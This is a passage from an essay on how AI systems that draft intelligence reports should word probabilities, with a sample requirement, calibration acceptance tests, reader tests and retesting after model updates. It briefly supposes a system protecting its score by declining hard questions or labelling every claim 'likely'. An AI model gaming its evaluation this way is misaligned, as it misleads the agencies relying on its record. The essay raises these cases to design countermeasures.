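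Even if both sections become law, somebody will have to work out how to check whether an AI system meets the standards. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of an Air Force wing pose this as an open research question. They worry that language models invent sources and give different answers to identical questions. They mention the standards of objectivity, political independence and traceable sources, but not the wording of uncertainty. That wording is probably easier to test than any of the standards they mention, since a program can count how often "likely" claims come true.

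### One judgment written five ways

Suppose storm damage has closed a port. An AI system estimates a 72 percent chance that the port will reopen to cargo ships by 1 March, based mostly on one satellite image. It could report this in at least five ways.

| Format | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Term only | The port is likely to reopen to cargo ships by 1 March. |
| Term with range | The port is likely (55 to 80 percent) to reopen to cargo ships by 1 March. |
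| Number only | There is a 72 percent chance that the port will reopen to cargo ships by 1 March. |
| Number with term | The port is likely (72 percent) to reopen to cargo ships by 1 March. |
| Number with basis | There is a 72 percent chance that the port will reopen to cargo ships by 1 March. The main evidence is a satellite image from 3 February that shows the channel clear. |

The term alone is the hardest to understand correctly. In the experiments on readers, printing the range beside the term raised the share of best estimates within the official range by more than 20 percentage points. A single number leaves even less to interpret. Some chatbot users disagreed about what a bare "85%" measured, but in all three formats with a number, the sentence makes clear that the number refers to the port reopening. Adding "likely" to "72 percent" probably does little harm because the two are consistent.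 Adding the basis statement is riskier because readers who learn that the evidence is weak may lower their estimate, even though the system has already taken the weakness into account.

The formats with a number are also the most precise. A reader who takes "likely" at its midpoint of 67.5 percent is off by 4.5 points when the system's estimate is 72 percent, which adds 0.002 to the expected Brier score. Real readers do worse, with an average squared error of about 0.017 if their readings vary as much as in Wintle and colleagues' experiment. The number doesn't need to be exact, because rounding 72 to "about 70 percent" adds only 0.0004 and avoids a digit the system probably can't justify.

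A reader could also mistake the range in the second format for the system's margin of error on this port, a disadvantage of ranges that Mandel and Irwin pointed out.

An inspector who checked the system's record a year later, using only the printed reports, would need numbers to calculate a proper Brier score. With terms alone, the inspector could only check whether 55 to 80 percent of the "likely" claims came true. Printing the number and the term together also exposes mistakes in the lookup, such as "very likely (72 percent)". From the basis statement, the inspector would know which image to look at. Printing all of this is useful even if a log also holds it, because reports get forwarded to people who don't have the log.

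ICD 203 clearly allows the term alone and the term with its range. It doesn't allow the two formats without a term in a finished report, even though the basis statement meets part of the directive's requirements. The number with the term seems to comply, because it includes the official word and ODNI's rule on terms doesn't forbid adding a number. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would support this format, because it requires both the terms and judgments that are as clear and precise as possible. It also lets an agency head expand on the standards without contradicting them, a power that could presumably be used to require a number beside every term.

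The best format for an intelligence report therefore combines the last two:

> The port is likely (about 70 percent) to reopen to cargo ships by 1 March. The main evidence is a satellite image from 3 February that shows the channel clear. No source has reported on the condition of the cranes.

The sentences about evidence contain no rating of high, moderate or low. If the analyst wants to add one, it should be their own, because the bill refers to "the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgment", which a program can't supply.

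### A sample requirement

A requirement for an AI system that drafts material for American analysts might read as follows.

1. The system attaches each probability to one claim that evidence could prove false. A forecast includes a date.
2. A program, not the language model, looks up the term in the first row of the ICD 203 scale. A probability on the boundary between two ranges gets the term nearer to 50 percent.
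3. The program prints the probability beside the term, rounded to the nearest 5 percent. Below 5 percent and above 95 percent, it rounds to the nearest whole percent. Below 1 percent and above 99 percent, it prints "less than 1 percent" or "more than 99 percent" and no term.
4. The system records the unrounded probability, how it got it, the model version, the sources and the date. Somebody adds the outcome when it is known.
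5. When the system reports a human analyst's judgment, it copies the analyst's term exactly and names the scale. Any estimate of its own goes in a separate sentence.
6. The system gives no estimate if nothing could settle the claim, or if it has neither evidence on the claim nor a tested record on questions of that kind. It then says so and gives the reason.
7. The system states the main evidence and the most important gap in sentences that contain no probability.

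Applying the first rule mostly involves deciding what counts as true. "The port will reopen by 1 March" could mean that one ship unloads by then or that normal traffic resumes. The record should include a criterion set in advance, such as "at least one cargo ship unloads at the main quay".

The second and third rules can attach different terms to the same rounded number. A probability of 78 percent becomes "likely (about 80 percent)" and 81 percent becomes "very likely (about 80 percent)". Looking up the term after rounding would make the two match, but it would mislabel 81 percent. The mismatch seems the smaller fault, since readers can see from the number that the two probabilities are nearly equal.

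For the port, the record might contain the following.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | At least one cargo ship unloads at the main quay by 1 March |
| Average probability from 20 runs | 80% |
| After correction from past forecasts | 72% |
| Printed | likely (about 70 percent) |
| Scale | ICD 203, first row |
| Model and correction | names and version numbers of both |
| Main source | satellite image, 3 February |
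| Outcome | blank until 1 March |

The record keeps both the model's original figure of 80 percent and the corrected figure of 72 percent. If the claims that the system puts at 72 percent come true 60 percent of the time, a developer needs the original figure to tell whether the model or the correction is at fault. The developer can also fit a new correction to the original figures without running the model again.

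The fifth rule matters most when a report from one country is used in another. Suppose a British report calls a dock strike a "realistic possibility". An American system has no clearly right translation for this, because the middle of the British range, 45 percent, is exactly where "unlikely" ends and "roughly even chance" begins on the American scale. The system should write that British analysts judged a strike "a realistic possibility (about 40 to 50 percent on the British scale)". If its own estimate is 30 percent, it can add that in a separate sentence. The reader can then see that the two estimates differ, which a blended figure would hide.

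Sometimes the system has to calculate with an inherited term. Suppose the ferry has a 90 percent chance of running if the dockers work and 20 percent if they strike. With a 45 percent chance of a strike, the ferry's chance is

0.55 × 90% + 0.45 × 20% = 58.5%

The result is 62 percent if the strike has a 40 percent probability, and 55 percent if it has a 50 percent probability. The term's imprecision changes the result by only 7 points, so the system can print "likely (about 60 percent)" and record the range. If the result ran from 30 to 80 percent, the reader would need to know that the estimate depended on what the British analysts meant by the term.

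The sixth rule gives AI systems the option that Kent reserved "possible" for, and it is easy to abuse. A system could protect its record by declining every hard question. The agency should therefore publish the share of claims without an estimate, and score each one as if the system had said 50 percent. Mandel and Barnes did this with the vague Canadian forecasts. If a system scores 0.10 on the 80 percent of claims it answers and declines the rest, its overall Brier score is

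0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.13

Declining then helps the system's score only when the system can't do better than a coin toss. Claims that nothing could settle must be left out of the calculation, because they have no outcome to score.

### The acceptance test

Before an agency relies on the system's terms, it should check them against claims whose outcomes it knows. The basic test takes all the claims labeled "likely" and asks whether between 55 and 80 percent were true. The share in a sample can differ from the system's long-run rate by chance, so the test needs a margin of error. A 95 percent Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is a good choice because it still works when the share is close to 0 or 100 percent. If a share s of n claims is true, the interval runs from the lower to the upper value of

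[s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. The system passes on a term if the whole interval lies inside the term's range.

Suppose 70 of 100 "likely" claims are true. With z² equal to 3.84, the middle of the interval is (0.70 + 0.0192)/1.0384, or 69.3 percent, and the margin on each side is 8.8 points. The interval runs from about 60 to 78 percent, so the system passes. If 35 of 50 claims are true, the share is the same, but the interval is wider and crosses the upper end of the range.

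| Term | True claims | 95 percent interval | Inside the range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| likely (55–80%) | 35 of 50 | 56–81% | no |
| likely (55–80%) | 70 of 100 | 60–78% | yes |
| almost certain (95–99%) | 97 of 100 | 91.5–99.0% | no |
| almost certain (95–99%) | 291 of 300 | 94.4–98.4% | no |
| almost certain (95–99%) | 485 of 500 | 95.1–98.2% | yes |

"Almost certain" needs many more claims because its range is only 4 points wide. The next table shows roughly how many claims each term needs if the share that comes true is exactly the midpoint of its range.

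| Terms | Width of range | Claims needed for each term |
|---|---|---|
| unlikely; likely | 25 points | 60 |
| very unlikely; very likely | 15 points | 110 |
| roughly even chance | 10 points | 380 |
| almost no chance; almost certain | 4 points | 460 |

The even-chance range is more than twice as wide as the one for "almost certain", but testing it takes nearly as many claims because chance variation is greatest near 50 percent. Testing all seven terms takes about 1,600 claims. If a fifth of the claims turn out to be unscorable, as with the Canadian forecasts, the agency has to start with about 2,000.

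These are minimums, and a well-calibrated system will often fail a test that uses only the minimum. With 100 "likely" claims, the system passes only if between 65 and 72 are true. A system whose "likely" claims are true 67.5 percent of the time in the long run would pass only about 60 percent of the time. With 200 claims, its chance of passing rises to about 94 percent. The test is much better at rejecting poorly calibrated systems. A system whose "likely" claims were true only half the time would have about 1 chance in 500 of passing with 100 claims.

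The agency should therefore reject the system's use of a term only when the interval lies wholly outside the range. An interval that crosses a boundary, as with 35 out of 50, is consistent with a good system, and the agency needs more cases. It should decide on the number of cases beforehand, because a tester who keeps adding claims and stops at the first pass will eventually accept some systems that should fail.

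The rule could arguably ignore the 99 percent upper limit for "almost certain", since it would be strange to hold a system back for being right too often. A system with 100 true claims out of 100, for example, has an interval from 96.3 to 100 percent. Without the upper limit, 73 true claims out of 73 are enough, but the first false claim raises the requirement to 110 claims and the second to 142. A system that is right exactly 97 percent of the time still needs about 460 claims. For "almost no chance", an agency that wants warning of disasters may not mind if the events happen less than 1 percent of the time, but it should be strict about the 5 percent upper limit.

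All these figures assume that the claims are independent. In practice, several claims often come from one report and are right or wrong together. Suppose the 100 "likely" claims come from 20 reports with five claims each, and the outcomes within a report have a correlation of 0.3. Dividing 100 by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 gives the equivalent of about 45 independent claims. A result of 70 percent then no longer passes. Using one claim from each report avoids the problem but requires more reports.

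A system can also pass without being very useful. If 70 percent of its claims are true, it can pass by labeling every claim "likely". Testing the recorded numbers as well would catch this. On those claims, giving 70 percent every time yields a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. A buyer could require a score clearly below that on the same claims, which the system can achieve only by giving higher probabilities to the true ones.

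The numbers can also be wrong when the label is right. Suppose 70 of 100 "likely" claims are true, but the system's recorded probabilities for them average 58 percent. The label passes, but 58 percent is outside the interval of 60 to 78, so the system is probably understating its probabilities. This doesn't much affect readers who see only "likely", but those who see "likely (about 60 percent)" get a number about 10 points too low. An agency that prints numbers therefore has to test them too.

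The claims in the test should resemble the ones the system will face. An agency can build a set of 2,000 questions about settled facts, such as dates and treaty terms, fairly quickly, but it has to wait for the outcomes of forecasts. A system that makes 20 "almost certain" forecasts a month would need almost two years to reach 460, and its makers will probably have replaced the model by then. Until a system has qualified for "almost certain", the program could cap the system's probabilities at 95 percent. Under the second rule, the system would then print "very likely (about 95 percent)". The cap gives up some precision, but it keeps the system from reporting more confidence than the agency has been able to check.

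### Testing the readers

A system can pass all of these tests and still mislead readers, so the agency should also test the printed sentences on the people who will use them. Survey panels are easier to recruit, but officials who read these reports every week may understand the words differently than panel members do.

The simplest test shows each reader a few sentences and asks what probability the system meant. When a sentence prints a number, an answer within 5 points of it should count as correct. The agency might require at least 80 percent of readers to answer correctly. If 45 of 50 do, the Wilson interval runs from 79 to 96 percent, and the format narrowly fails because the lower end is below 80 percent. If 90 of 100 do, the interval runs from 83 to 94 percent and the format passes. Each reader should count only once, since several answers from one person aren't independent.

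Getting the number right isn't enough if people then ignore it, as some of those who worked with algorithms did. The test should therefore include a decision with known costs. For example, a trading company earns $400,000 if it sends a ship and the port is open, and loses $600,000 if the port is closed. Sending the ship pays if the chance of reopening is above 60 percent. At 72 percent, the company gains an average of

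0.72 × $400,000 − 0.28 × $600,000 = $120,000

Readers who answer "72 percent" but keep the ship at home have understood the sentence without trusting it, though some may just dislike risk. To separate the two, the agency should give a second group the same choice, but describe the probability as the chance of drawing a certain marble from an urn. The difference between the groups measures how much people discount the number because it came from an AI.

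Another comparison tests the basis statement. Half of the readers see only the estimate, and half also see the sentences about the satellite image and the cranes. The average reading should be the same in both groups. If readings have a standard deviation of 13 points, as they did for "likely" in Wintle and colleagues' experiment, the test needs about 106 readers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point shift. Few agencies could spare that many officials, but they could use analysts for this comparison, since ratings of the evidence shift analysts' estimates too.

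The agency should also include sentences with no probability, because readers may take an unmarked claim as certain. If they do, the system has to give a probability for every important claim or mark which of those claims a person has checked.

### Retesting after an update

A correction fitted to one model may not suit the next, even if the next is more accurate, so the agency has to repeat the acceptance test whenever the model changes. It also has to repeat the test when the instructions, the search tool or the document collection changes, because any of these changes could alter the probabilities. ODNI takes a similarly broad view of change, requiring agencies to give at least 30 days' notice of expected changes to AI, including its hardware, software or data, if these could seriously disrupt another agency's work.

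The retest is quick when the questions are about settled facts. The agency runs the stored questions through both versions and compares the terms. Suppose the new version gives a different term on 60 of 500 questions, mostly "very likely" where the old one gave "likely". The agency should check those 60 answers first. If about 87 percent of them are right, the new version's higher probabilities are justified, but if only 65 percent are, it has become overconfident. The agency should still repeat the full test on all the questions, because answers whose term stayed the same may have become less accurate.

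Old forecasting questions are less useful. If the port reopened on 20 February and the new model's training data include news from March, the answer may already be in those data. The model would then look very well calibrated on the stored questions but might be no better than before on new ones. The test should use only questions whose outcomes came after the end of the training data, and the system must not be able to look up the answers.

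This means waiting for new outcomes, and early results from small samples will be inconclusive. If 70 of 100 "likely" forecasts came true with the old version and 60 of 100 do with the new one, the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 6.7 points, so it could easily be chance. Detecting a real fall of that size 80 percent of the time would take about 350 forecasts from each version. An agency could instead run both versions on the same live questions for a few months, so that differences in question difficulty don't affect the comparison.

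An update can also make it look as if the world has changed. Suppose the system gave the port a 72 percent chance last week and gives it 84 percent today, so that "likely" becomes "very likely". A reader will assume that good news has arrived. The record allows the agency to check this, by running the old version on today's sources:

| Model | Sources | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| old | last week's | 72% |
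| old | today's | 74% |
| new | today's | 84% |

Only 2 of the 12 points come from the new sources, and the other 10 come from the change of model. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would require reports to state whether their major judgments differ from earlier ones, and a reader would also need to know that the evidence had hardly changed. Comparing the old and new models is impossible if the supplier withdraws the old one on the day it releases the new one, so a contract should require the supplier to keep both available for a few months.
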